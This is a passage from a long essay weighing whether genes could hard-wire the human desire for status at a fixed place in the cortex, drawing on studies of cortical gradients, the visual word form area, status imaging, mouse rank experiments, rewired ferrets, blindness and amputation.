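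Some of his evidence comes from a 2023 article by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that a newborn's cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. If they are right, anything useful a newborn does must come from lower in the brain.

Byrnes also relies on the cortex being similar throughout. The same sheet of tissue handles vision, hearing, language and planning, and he believes it uses much the same algorithm everywhere. The number of layers ranges from three to six or more, but the transitions between thinner and thicker kinds are gradual, as you would expect from one learning method with different settings. This would be strange if the areas ran unrelated programs. Zador, who puts far more weight on innate structure, agrees that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring.

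The best evidence on the other side concerns faces and places. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that humans recognise face-like objects even in the womb. Adults have an area of cortex specialised for faces, and people who lose this area have lasting trouble with faces. Rats have "place cells" in the hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time pups explore outside the nest.

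These findings are compatible with Byrnes's view, though they don't favour it. The early preference for faces could come from the brainstem, which has its own visual system. The adult face area shows that the cortex ends up specialised, but not that it began that way. Zador himself says that the tendency of place cells to form maps is innate, while the maps are learned. Byrnes allows for an inborn tendency to learn one kind of thing quickly.

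Experiments with babies are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. The evidence from newborns' movements is also incomplete, because a cortex that controls nothing at birth might still contain inborn wiring that comes into use later. On balance, the evidence favours Byrnes on detailed content, but it doesn't rule out inborn exceptions, and he expects there may be a few.

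Turner noted that his argument could hold even if parts of the cortex didn't learn from scratch. It requires only that the concept in question is learned and ends up in neurons that can't be predicted from genes. If every baby were born with a rudimentary concept of a person, "podcast" and "colleague" would still have to be learned. But genes could attach a reward to the rudimentary concept, and later learning could build on it.

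### Miller's objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied to Turner and Pope in October 2022. He argued that research on heredity had already refuted them. Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in a given population, that goes with differences in their genes:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of political values was about 0.4, and he listed dozens of other heritable values, from religiosity to vegetarianism. Heritability also tends to rise with age. For intelligence, it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller thought it should fall with age if genes merely set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience did the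 rest.

The figures are good evidence that genes influence values, but Turner and Pope had not denied that. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in people's values. The dispute is about how genes influence values, and twin studies can't show that for these values or for status. Miller's list includes voter turnout, for example. Elections are far too recent for natural selection to have built a detector for them, so genes must affect turnout through something more general, such as temperament.

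Byrnes has a plausible explanation for the rise with age. A girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her will not be authoritarian as a child if she is sheltered and never hears those ideas. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is much more likely to find the ideas that suit her. Some inborn rewards also change as the body matures, as the sex drive does at puberty.

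Miller's second objection was that genes don't have to "scan" an adult body to build a spine or a retina, so it is odd to demand that they scan an adult brain. If that demand were fair, he argued, no complex organ could have evolved. But the cells of a spine take their positions from chemical signals that form in much the same pattern in every embryo, whereas the neurons that represent "colleague" get that role from one person's experience.

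His most useful point was that genes can leave out any information that a child is sure to encounter. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, and the air always supplies it. Similarly, the approval and disapproval that nearly every child meets could reliably produce a concern with status, even though the genome contains no description of status. Turner could accept this. He told Miller that evolution had shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely, and that he was denying only that genes could specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death.

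### Is "inaccessible" too strong a word?

Turner called human values "inaccessible" to the genome, and several readers complained that the word overstated his claim. They might say the genome specifies a value directly where he would say it influences the value indirectly.

One suggestion was that genes could pick out a concept by example. Suppose the genome contained rough equivalents of ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some process could present these examples and find the neurons that respond to them most strongly. The examples would only need to define a tree well enough to single out the right neurons. Genes might identify death similarly, as what follows severe illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner agreed that this was possible in principle but thought that such schemes usually fail when someone tries to implement them. Nobody has found a search process like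 this in the brain. The clues to death are also harder to supply than pictures, because "severe illness" is itself a learned concept.

Crude cues from the senses are more promising. Young geese follow the first suitable object they see in the hours after hatching, even if it is a boot or a box. Their genes contain no picture of their mother, but a rough visual cue is enough because she is nearly always the first such object they see. For people, the cue might be a smile, a warm tone of voice or the face that a baby sees most often. Turner accepted such mechanisms too, and called them indirect because the inborn part responds to a sight or a sound and the rest has to be learned.

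So part of the disagreement was about words, but there is also a factual question of how precisely genes can influence a single abstract value. One reader proposed testing this by looking for a gene whose only noticeable effect is to change how its carriers think about, say, seeking power. Such a gene would suggest very fine control, whatever the mechanism. But it would be hard to show that the gene had no other effects, and a gene that simply made people bolder would not count.

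Turner's argument rules out explaining the desire for status by genes that directly connect an inborn signal to a learned thought. Genes could connect reward to the sight of a smiling face, but they could not have wired Marblestone's shame to the thought of Yann LeCun listening to a podcast. The argument still allows the signal and the thought to become connected during life. It would fail if the neurons that represent status reliably ended up in the same place in everyone, as Sutskever's guess about coordinates in the cortex requires.

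## Could genes point to a fixed place in the cortex?

Most areas of the cortex are in roughly the same place in everyone, as the fixed-location hypothesis requires. This is true even of an area whose content people have to learn.

The visual word form area is a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere that, in readers, responds more strongly to words than to faces or objects. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have prepared a place for it. Yet Liu, Granovetter and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex*, cite scans of 54 right-handed young adults in which 47 had word-selective cortex only on the left, five had it on both sides and none had it only on the right. The area's position also doesn't depend on the reader's native language.

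A skill that genes don't encode, such as reading, can still end up in a predictable place in the cortex. If our ancestors had happened to inherit a link between that place and reward, people today might enjoy the mere sight of text. Sutskever guessed that something like this happened with status.

### Why areas form where they do

In the embryo, chemical gradients give the cells of the cortex their first information about position. A protein called FGF8 spreads from the front of the developing cortex towards the back, becoming less concentrated as it goes. According to *FGF8-mediated gene regulation affects regional identity in human cerebral organoids*, it promotes prefrontal areas and inhibits areas at the back, such as the visual cortex, which is well established in mice. The study tested FGF8 on human organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish. It changed the activity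 of some of the expected genes but had only a limited effect on the tissue's overall identity.

Two other proteins, Emx2 and Pax6, switch genes on and off inside the cells and have opposite gradients. Emx2 promotes the development of areas towards the back and midline, and Pax6 those towards the front and side. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits*, a 2025 review, reports that mice without Emx2 have larger front and side areas than usual and smaller back areas, and that the nerve fibres from the thalamus shift to match. The gradients form before those fibres reach the cortex, and *Molecular signatures of cortical expansion in the human foetal brain* describes the same order in people.

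The levels of two proteins in a cell are, in effect, a pair of coordinates, so Sutskever's comparison with GPS is more apt than it sounds, although the coordinates may be imprecise. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, mapped gene activity in more than 18 million cells from human fetal cortex. Of 49 subtypes of excitatory neuron, 22 became gradually more common towards the front or the back. The researchers found only one sharp border, between the primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes through the thalamus, and the neighbouring secondary visual cortex. The border was present at 20 weeks of gestation but not at 18.

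Qian and colleagues sampled only eight areas and could not precisely identify the primary areas for touch and hearing, so there may be other sharp borders. But if most areas change gradually into their neighbors, a molecular address will usually specify a zone rather than a point.

The sharp border also bears on an old dispute over whether cells inherit their position from the gradients (the "protomap" view) or the cortex starts out as a uniform sheet that incoming fibres, especially those from the thalamus, divide into areas (the "protocortex" view). Qian and colleagues found evidence for both, because the gradients were widespread but the visual border appeared only in neurons that had finished migrating, possibly under the influence of fibres from the thalamus. This matters for the fixed-location hypothesis because a location that depends on incoming fibres can change when those fibres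 change.

Sutskever gave Patel a different reason for the existence of regions, which was that neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. Long connections take up space and energy, so a brain does well to keep this sum small:

W = Σ cᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. W is small when strongly connected neurons are close together, which is a good reason for speech neurons to gather in one region. But W depends only on distances, so flipping the whole layout from left to right wouldn't change it. Short wiring therefore explains why regions exist but not why they are in the same place in everyone. Something else must fix their positions, most likely the gradients and the connections between distant parts of the brain.

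### Connections that predict where words will go

The word area is a good test of how much long-range connections matter, because researchers can scan children before they learn to read. In one study, researchers scanned 14 children at about age five, when none of them could read, and again at eight, when all of them could read and had a word area. At five, the patch of cortex that would become the word area had responded no more to letters than to faces or made-up letters. In eight other children, who could already read at five, that patch responded more to letters. The stronger response to letters seems to develop as children learn to read.

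For 11 of the non-readers, the researchers also had scans that trace the brain's long bundles of fibres. For each tiny cube of cortex in the region, they recorded which other parts of the brain it was connected to at age five and how strongly it responded to words at age eight. They trained a statistical model on ten of the children, used it to predict the eleventh child's word responses from that child's early connections, and repeated this for each child in turn.

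The predictions from connections matched the real responses with an average correlation of about 0.47 (on a transformed scale). Predictions from the average of the other children's word maps reached only 0.26. The word area predicted from connections was, on average, 1.3 millimetres from the real one. The future word area already had stronger connections than the neighbouring face area did to parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes that probably handle language.

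A child's own connections predicted where their word area would form better than the location of other children's word areas did. This supports the idea that learned content settles in a predictable place, but it also suggests that connections would specify that place better than coordinates. The sample was small, and the study could not show that the connections caused the word area to form there. Five-year-olds have also seen a lot of print, even if they can't read it.

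Two of the same researchers later worked on a study of newborns, who have seen no written words. In *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) used scans of 40 babies in their first week of life to measure how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together, which is a rough sign of connection. The site of the future word area was more closely linked to language regions than the face and scene areas were. Its links to the language network as a whole were no stronger than those of the object areas, but its links to the two classic language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, were stronger. Because newborns have no word area, Li and colleagues had to use standard maps for the site, and they expected its exact position within the mapped zone to vary between babies.

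Liu and colleagues note that left-handers, especially those who process language mainly in the right hemisphere, do not show the usual pattern of a word area on the left. *The reading brain*, a 2026 review, describes the area as a place where visual pathways meet pathways to language. If that is why the brain processes words there, the area's location is a by-product of how brain regions are connected.

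### Does status have a place?

The first requirement is that status be represented in the same place in different people. Two brain-imaging studies published in the same issue of *Neuron* in 2008 made this look plausible.

NIMH's *Human Brain Appears "Hard-Wired" for Hierarchy* describes an experiment by Caroline Zink and colleagues in which 72 people played a computer game for money. The researchers fixed the results and used a computer to simulate the other players, but participants believed that they had earned their rank by skill and that a better and a worse player were in other rooms. They knew that the others' scores would not affect their own winnings, and the researchers told them to ignore those scores. Even so, the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, responded as much to a possible rise or fall in rank as to money. Just seeing the superior player activated an area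 near the front of the brain. When ranks could change, activity also increased in the middle of the frontal lobe and in deeper areas involved in emotion.

The other study was *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), by Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato. In 19 people, gaining a good reputation activated parts of the striatum that money also activated. The same researchers' follow-up, *The roles of the medial prefrontal cortex and striatum in reputation processing* (2009), made a proposal that looks quite like Sutskever's guess, that the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, represents how others see us, and the striatum represents how much that is worth.

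To test this, they scanned 26 people who were judging sentences such as "I never drop litter on the street". Participants rated how well each sentence described them, rated how socially acceptable the behaviour was, or counted how often a certain character appeared. In half the sessions, they believed that two strangers were watching their answers on a screen next door. The medial prefrontal cortex was especially active when people described themselves, and more so with an audience. The striatum was also strongly active when people answered in front of the observers. Being watched might make anyone more alert, so the counting task, which reveals little about a person, was a useful control.

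Later studies of rank found signals in several other places:

- Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012), in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, found that activity in the amygdala tracked what people had learned about a social hierarchy but not a non-social one.
- *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning* reported rank signals in the left amygdala and the front of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The medial prefrontal cortex had a weaker signal, and only for a hierarchy that included the participant.
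- Ligneul and colleagues (2017), in *Social brains and divides*, found signals of competitive rank on the right side of the brain, in the outer prefrontal cortex and the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the temporal lobe.
- Mason, Magee and Fiske (2014), in *Neural substrates of social status inference*, linked judgements of status to regions that people use to work out what others are thinking.

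Some of this variety comes from the experiments. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* notes that activity patterns differ with the pictures and tasks that researchers use, although some regions recur, including the amygdala, the hippocampus, the striatum and parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. This recurrence is good evidence that status reliably involves certain regions, but they are far apart and some are outside the cortex, so it is poor evidence for a single status region. Most of these studies also measured rank in a game or a learned ranking, which may have little to do with the wish to be admired.

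### Changing a mouse's rank

Brain scans only show that activity goes along with status. In mice, researchers can change the activity and see what happens to rank. They often measure rank with the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one has to push the other out or back away.

In 2011 Wang and colleagues reported in *Bidirectional Control of Social Hierarchy by Synaptic Efficacy in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* that mouse rankings were fairly stable and largely consistent across several kinds of test. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex received stronger excitatory input in high-ranking mice than in their subordinate cage mates. According to *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*, when the researchers gave low-ranking mice proteins that strengthen these connections in the upper (dorsal) part of the region, the mice rose in rank.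 Proteins that weaken the connections made high-ranking mice fall in rank.

In 2017, Zhou and colleagues used light to stimulate the pathway from part of the thalamus to the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex in mice. This was enough to make a mouse win and move up in rank, according to *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*. Winning also strengthened the pathway, which may help explain the "winner effect", in which one victory makes the next more likely. The mice were male, according to Science News' *Brain activity helps build an alpha male*.

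*Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit* (2023) repeated part of this work. Stimulated mice pushed significantly more, and low-ranking ones tended to rise in rank, though this result was less clear. The study also examined a pathway from the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex to the striatum. Low-ranking mice needed this pathway to push against dominant opponents, but stimulating it did not make them push more.

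More recent work makes the prefrontal cortex look less special. *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice*, a 2025 review, reports that different types of neuron within the region are active during pushing and retreating, and that inhibiting one type makes mice more competitive while inhibiting another makes them less so. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata to the dorsal raphe*, a March 2026 study, reports that stimulating neurons in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain, also raised mice's rank in the tube test. Researchers can evidently change rank by acting on any of several points in a larger network.

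These experiments show that activity in certain places can cause a mouse to gain rank, but not that the mouse wants rank. A mouse that pushes harder or gives up later will win more often whether or not it wants rank. And since dominance in mice depends on pushing, the experiments provide very little evidence about prestige.

### Why activity does not reveal an inborn value

The striatum responds to money, which people learn to want, so its response to status doesn't show that the desire for status is inborn. The simplest conclusion, drawn in *For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008), is that the striatum carries a common reward signal for both. In the learning formula, a learned value V could produce that activity as easily as an inborn reward r.

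Zink concluded that the processing of rank "seems to be hard-wired" because it happened even when people were not explicitly competing. But that shows only that the processing was automatic, and learned skills can be automatic too. Fluent readers, for example, can't help reading a word put in front of them.

Activity in a brain region also does not show that the region is devoted to status. *Neuroethology of Primate Social Behavior* (Chang, Brent and colleagues, 2014) argues that most circuits involved in social behaviour also do related non-social work, and that evolution repeatedly adapted older mechanisms for social use. The medial prefrontal cortex, for example, is active when people think about their own traits and when they try to follow a cartoon character's thoughts.

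To support the fixed-location hypothesis, researchers would have to find an unlearned connection between a patch of cortex and the reward system, and show that this connection gives the patch a positive value. They would also have to show that if the patch came to represent something else, the person or animal would want that instead. None of the studies of status described here attempted this.

### Four kinds of address

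"A place in the cortex" could mean several things, and the differences matter when the brain develops in an unusual way.

A **fixed coordinate** is one particular spot in one hemisphere. This is the most literal reading of Sutskever's guess.

A **coordinate valid in either hemisphere** marks a spot on the left and the mirror-image spot on the right. Genes can specify this more easily because the same broad gradients pattern both hemispheres.

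A **position defined by its connections** is whichever patch of cortex receives certain inputs and sends outputs to certain places. The word area seems to be an example.

A **cell type defined by its molecules** is a set of neurons with a distinctive combination of active genes, wherever they are. Genes could direct reward wiring towards cells with the right molecules on their surface. The neuron types that Qian and colleagues found only in the primary visual cortex might be precise enough targets. Many other types are spread across large parts of the cortex. Cell types in the hypothalamus may make better targets.

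Suppose genes use one of these addresses to attach reward to the representation of status. The table shows what should happen if a patch of cortex loses its usual input early in life and takes on another function, or if a child loses a hemisphere.

| Kind of address | The marked patch takes on another job | A hemisphere is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinate | The person wants whatever the patch now represents and loses the inborn wish for status | The wish disappears if the marked hemisphere is lost, and survives if the other one is |
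| Coordinate valid in either hemisphere | The same, if the patches on both sides change jobs | The wish survives if the mirror-image region represents status |
| Position defined by its connections | The wish survives if status moves to a patch that has the right connections | The wish survives if the remaining hemisphere has, or develops, a patch with those connections |
| Cell type defined by its molecules | The reward stays with the old patch if its cells keep their molecules, and may move if the new input changes them | The wish survives if the remaining hemisphere has the same cells and they represent status |

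All of these predictions concern an inborn desire for status. Someone who lost it might still learn to want status for what it brings, so a researcher would have to look for a weaker or different desire as well as a complete absence of one.

The table shows that Sutskever's objection is narrower than he suggested. Even if every region can move into one hemisphere, that seriously weakens only the case for a fixed coordinate, because the other kinds of address could exist on both sides. Changes within a hemisphere are a harder test for any address based on coordinates. The prediction for cell types is the least certain, because a neuron's molecules can depend on its input. Qian and colleagues cite rodent studies in which disrupting vision made neurons in the primary visual cortex more like those in neighboring areas.

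### The right place with the wrong content

Genes could use a fixed place in the cortex to target a reward only if that place represented the same content in everyone. The word area broadly meets this condition, since it responds to written words in nearly all readers. But a reward attached to it would make text pleasant in general, whether it was a letter of praise or a letter of dismissal.

The same problem is worse for status. If the medial prefrontal cortex represents how others see us, it has to represent their contempt as well as their admiration. Genes that rewarded activity in the whole region would make contempt as attractive as admiration. They would have to reward activity only in the neurons that represent a good reputation, but a cube of cortex two millimetres wide, about the size a scanner can pick out, contains well over a hundred thousand neurons. Turner argues that which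 of those neurons come to represent admiration depends on what each person learns.

One result from Zink's experiment might support the hypothesis. According to NIMH, doing better than the superior player activated areas higher up and towards the front of the brain, while doing worse than the inferior player activated lower areas associated with emotional pain and frustration. So the areas that respond to gains and losses of rank may be far enough apart for genes to target them separately. However, NIMH says the upper areas control the planning of actions. Rewarding activity there would presumably make all sorts of planning attractive, including plans that have nothing to do with other people.

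Areas of cortex close to the senses are the most likely to represent the same things in everyone. Chang and colleagues report that specialised social mechanisms, such as cells that respond to faces, tend to lie near the input stages of the brain, while later stages mix social and non-social information. A person's standing depends on faces, words and memories together, so the brain probably represents it in the later stages, where a fixed location is least likely to have the same meaning in everyone. Genes that pointed to a rough area might still make people unusually interested in what others think of them. But the brain would need some other way to tell admiration from contempt before it could make people prefer admiration.

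## What does the rewiring of cortex after blindness or injury show?

Patel doubted the fixed-location hypothesis because the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other functions. Neuroscientists call this cortical remapping, a change in what a patch of cortex does after it loses its usual input or receives a different one.

Even if remapping is common, genes might still build in the desire for status by targeting a fixed patch of cortex. Natural selection has worked almost entirely on brains that develop normally, so this method could have worked well for our ancestors even if it fails after surgery or blindness. But if genes do work this way, the desire should go wrong in people whose patch has taken on a different function. To refute the hypothesis, researchers would have to find someone whose patch had changed function but whose desire for status had not changed.

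### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

A newborn ferret's brain is so immature that fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex. Researchers can therefore change what input a patch of cortex will receive before any arrives. In the operation that *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes, surgeons damage the superior colliculus, where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex by its usual route. *Induction of functional retinal projections to the somatosensory system* (1985) had already reported sending fibres from the eye into the touch system.

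In a normal visual cortex, each neuron prefers edges at a certain angle, and neurons with the same preference sit together. Around some points, the preferred angles are arranged like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and found the same arrangement in their auditory cortex. The neurons there were as selective about angle as neurons in the visual cortex, but the map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. The sideways connections between neurons partly resembled those of visual cortex and partly those of auditory cortex. In two ordinary ferrets, the stripes produced no measurable response in the auditory cortex. So input from the eyes had organised much of this tissue without making it identical to visual cortex.

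Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then asked how such an animal experiences a light. They rewired only one hemisphere, so they could show a light to either the normal or the rewired side of the brain. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets learned to go left when they saw a light with the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, which means they treated activity in their auditory cortex as sight.

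The ferrets were not relying on a surviving part of the normal visual pathway. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, by Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023), they still responded to the light after the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to the light but still responded to sound. Before losing the auditory cortex, they could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

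This result is hard to reconcile with an address based on coordinates, whether it marks one spot or a matching pair of spots in the two hemispheres. The same spot took on a different function when it received different input, and the ferrets' trained response matched the new function. An address defined by connections fits the result much better. An address based on cell type remains possible, because the cells in the rewired cortex may or may not have kept their molecular identity.

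But the ferrets had lived with their altered wiring since birth, so the rest of the brain had plenty of time to learn what activity in that patch meant. They had also learned the value of going left through training. Nobody had tested whether an inborn liking for a sight, or fear of it, would still occur when a new patch processed that sight, or would remain tied to activity in the old patch.

*Acceleration of visually cued conditioned fear through the auditory pathway* (2004) came closer to this question, reporting that animals learned to fear a visual cue faster when its signals took the auditory route. This slightly supports Sutskever's guess, because it suggests that a route's existing wiring can make it easier to learn to fear whatever cue the route carries. However, the animals still had to learn the fear. The auditory route also includes the thalamus as well as the cortex, so the cortical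 patch may have contributed little.

### Reading with the visual cortex

Blindness changes the input to the cortex without brain surgery. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that the primary visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille. This activity could have been a side effect, so Leonardo Cohen's team tried to disrupt it with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it. Pulses over the back of the head doubled blind readers' errors, compared with pulses fired into the air.

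Makin and Krakauer find this result suspicious. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the part of the touch cortex that serves the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* later reported that pulses over the same region also made people born blind worse at producing verbs, and that most of their errors were in meaning. Cohen's pulses may therefore have disrupted the readers' language processing. They may also have affected other parts of the brain, because the effects of repeated pulses spread.

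Brain scans also suggest that the visual cortex of blind people processes language. Its response grows as the language gets more complex, according to *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* that people who show more of this activity do better on grammar tests, and that the visual cortex of people born blind also responds to the difficulty of spoken arithmetic. Much of this evidence comes from work by Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins. She has proposed that human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that the same area could take on many different functions, depending on the information it receives.

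There are less dramatic explanations. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind synchronize* found that the primary visual cortex of blind people follows the rhythm of intelligible speech, so it may be responding partly to sound. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* attributes the use of visual cortex for language to Hebbian learning, which occurs in every brain and strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

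Suppose evolution had marked a spot in the visual cortex to make people enjoy some kind of sight. If Bedny is right, a person born blind would get that reward from processing difficult sentences instead, and should enjoy grammar more than other people do. This sounds absurd, but it follows from either kind of coordinate. None of these experiments measured enjoyment.

### Did the cortex really change jobs?

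Makin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, think that neuroscientists have been far too quick to say that a patch of cortex has changed jobs. They argue that true reorganisation has to meet three conditions:

1. The area receives a new input or, if it controls movement, sends a new output.
2. It performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a typical brain.
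3. These changes matter for what the person or animal does.

They conclude that no known case meets all three, even in early life. In most cases that look like reorganisation, the area has strengthened an ability it already had.

They accept that the rewired ferrets meet the first two conditions, but say that the ferrets' behaviour only required detecting a signal, which auditory cortex does anyway. The primary areas for sight and hearing have much the same basic circuit, and Sur and colleagues had suggested in their original report on rewired ferrets that such areas perform similar operations on any input. This argument is reasonable, but it slightly understates what the ferrets could do, since telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than detecting a light.

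Their case is stronger for blindness. Most of the non-visual activity is in the higher visual areas, and some of these respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. Sighted people who learned to read Braille by touch also came to activate the visual word form area. One region that normally responds to the sight of bodies responds in blind people when they feel the shape of a hand. When blind people hear sounds associated with different kinds of object, the pattern of activity in one large visual region resembles the pattern that pictures of those objects produce in sighted people. In all these cases, the area seems to process its usual kind of information, received through a different sense.

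Children born with dense cataracts have had them removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately and were even susceptible to some visual illusions, which would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. But they may have had some vision before the operation, which could have kept the visual system working.

The best causal evidence comes from cats born deaf, which are better than hearing cats at locating things at the far edge of their vision and at detecting movement. Researchers cooled parts of the deaf cats' auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds removed the cats' advantage in locating things by sight, and cooling a different area removed their advantage in detecting movement. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no significant effect on their vision. So an area for locating sounds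 had become useful for locating things by sight, which is a much smaller change than switching to an unrelated function.

Makin and Krakauer's critique helps the fixed-location hypothesis, although they don't discuss it. If a brain area tends to represent the same subject whichever sense supplies the information, its coordinates are a better guide to its content than Patel's objection suggests. For example, a reward attached to the area that represents bodies would still reward perceiving bodies in someone who had known them only by touch. An address of any of the four kinds could still work after such a change in the senses.

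### Body maps after an amputation

Losing a limb is another way for cortex to lose its input. The touch cortex contains a map of the body, in which the hand lies next to the face. In the early monkey experiments, the changes after the loss of a finger extended no more than about 2 millimetres. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes a later study of a monkey that had lost all feeling in one arm. The researchers reported "massive cortical reorganization", in which signals from the face had spread over the arm's entire area of the map, a distance of 10 to 14 millimetres.

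Most studies of human amputees compared them with other people, so they could not show how any one person's map had changed. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, including senior author Makin, scanned three adults before and after planned amputations. They scanned each person twice before the operation and again three and six months after it. One returned after a year and a half and another after five years. For comparison, they also scanned 16 people with both arms over six months.

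Before surgery, the participants tapped their fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes in the scanner. Afterwards they repeated these movements, but tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand, the missing hand that an amputee can still feel. These attempts were more than imagination, because the muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted, and imagining the movement did not produce the same activity.

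The hand map barely changed after amputation. For each finger, the pattern of activity before surgery correlated between 0.68 and 0.91 with the pattern six months after it. Schone and colleagues also trained a program to recognise which finger a person was moving, using scans from either before or after the amputation, and tested it on scans from the other period. At the last visit it was right about 90, 67 and 89 per cent of the time for the three participants. The participant with the lowest score had already had trouble moving the hand before the amputation. The lip area did not expand into the hand area in these participants or in 26 other amputees, who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average.

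Schone and colleagues convincingly explain why earlier studies concluded that the face had taken over the hand's cortex. Researchers had assigned each area of cortex to whichever remaining body part activated it most. This method couldn't assign any area to a missing hand, and a monkey can't report feeling a phantom hand. Researchers therefore assigned the hand's area to the face, even if the face activated it only weakly.

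The study had only three participants, and some of the comparisons showed a slight loss of detail in the finger patterns. All three were adults, and other researchers have seen remapping in children who lost a limb. This limits the study as a test of the fixed-location hypothesis, which requires coordinates to be reliable while a child is growing up. In an adult, at least, a coordinate can keep its content for years after the usual input has stopped.

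### Replies to the critique

Xiao and colleagues replied to Makin and Krakauer in an August 2026 review of blindness. They accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. But they doubt that the strengthening of existing inputs can explain why the visual cortex of blind people responds to the grammar of a sentence or the difficulty of a sum. Seeing has little in common with either, so the area doesn't seem to be doing the same work with input from a different sense.

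People born blind show stronger or more specialised responses to speech and arithmetic in the visual cortex than people who lost their sight as adults, as you would expect if young cortex is more flexible. But some visual areas become specialised for recognising voices even in people who went blind later.

Part of this dispute is about words. Xiao and colleagues use "functional reorganization" for any change in when a region becomes active and which other regions it works with, without claiming that the region has acquired entirely new computations or new anatomical connections. Clinicians also still use the term freely. *Beyond motor recovery*, a September 2026 review of facial palsy, describes a rapid and lasting reorganisation of the motor cortex after damage to the facial nerve.

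The review's evidence about connections is more useful for working out how genes could target the brain region that handles status. In blind people, including some born without eyes, activity in neighbouring visual areas is still coordinated according to the usual map of the visual field. But the same cortex works more closely than usual with regions involved in language and the control of attention. If a region marked for status also kept its internal layout but changed which regions it worked with, genes could still target it, but it would hold the wrong content. Identifying the region by its connections would work better, provided that these were the connections that carry the content and not merely those present at birth.

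I would not put much weight on either side's evidence in explaining status, because nearly all of it comes from areas at or near the input stages of the cortex, and the brain probably represents a person's status in later stages. Makin and Krakauer say it is an open question whether the ferret experiment would have worked if the researchers had sent visual input to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks the circuit that the primary sensory areas share.

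### Pride in people who have never seen it

Patel's question was about desires, such as the wish to be liked. The best-known evidence on social emotion in blind people comes from judo.

Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto studied competitors at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. A photographer who did not know the purpose of the study took pictures of the athletes straight after their matches, and the researchers scored each movement for intensity from 0 to 5. Sighted winners tilted their heads back, smiled, raised their arms, clenched their fists and expanded their chests. Losers slumped their shoulders and narrowed their chests.

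Twelve of the blind athletes had been blind from birth, and six of them had won. According to Penn State's *Pride*, a textbook chapter, these winners raised their arms, made fists and expanded the chest and torso more than the losers, while the losers slumped and narrowed their chests more. Winners and losers did not clearly differ in smiling, tilting the head back or holding the arms out. *Pride* concludes that four of the pride movements are universal and three are not, but comparing six winners with six losers can easily miss a real difference.

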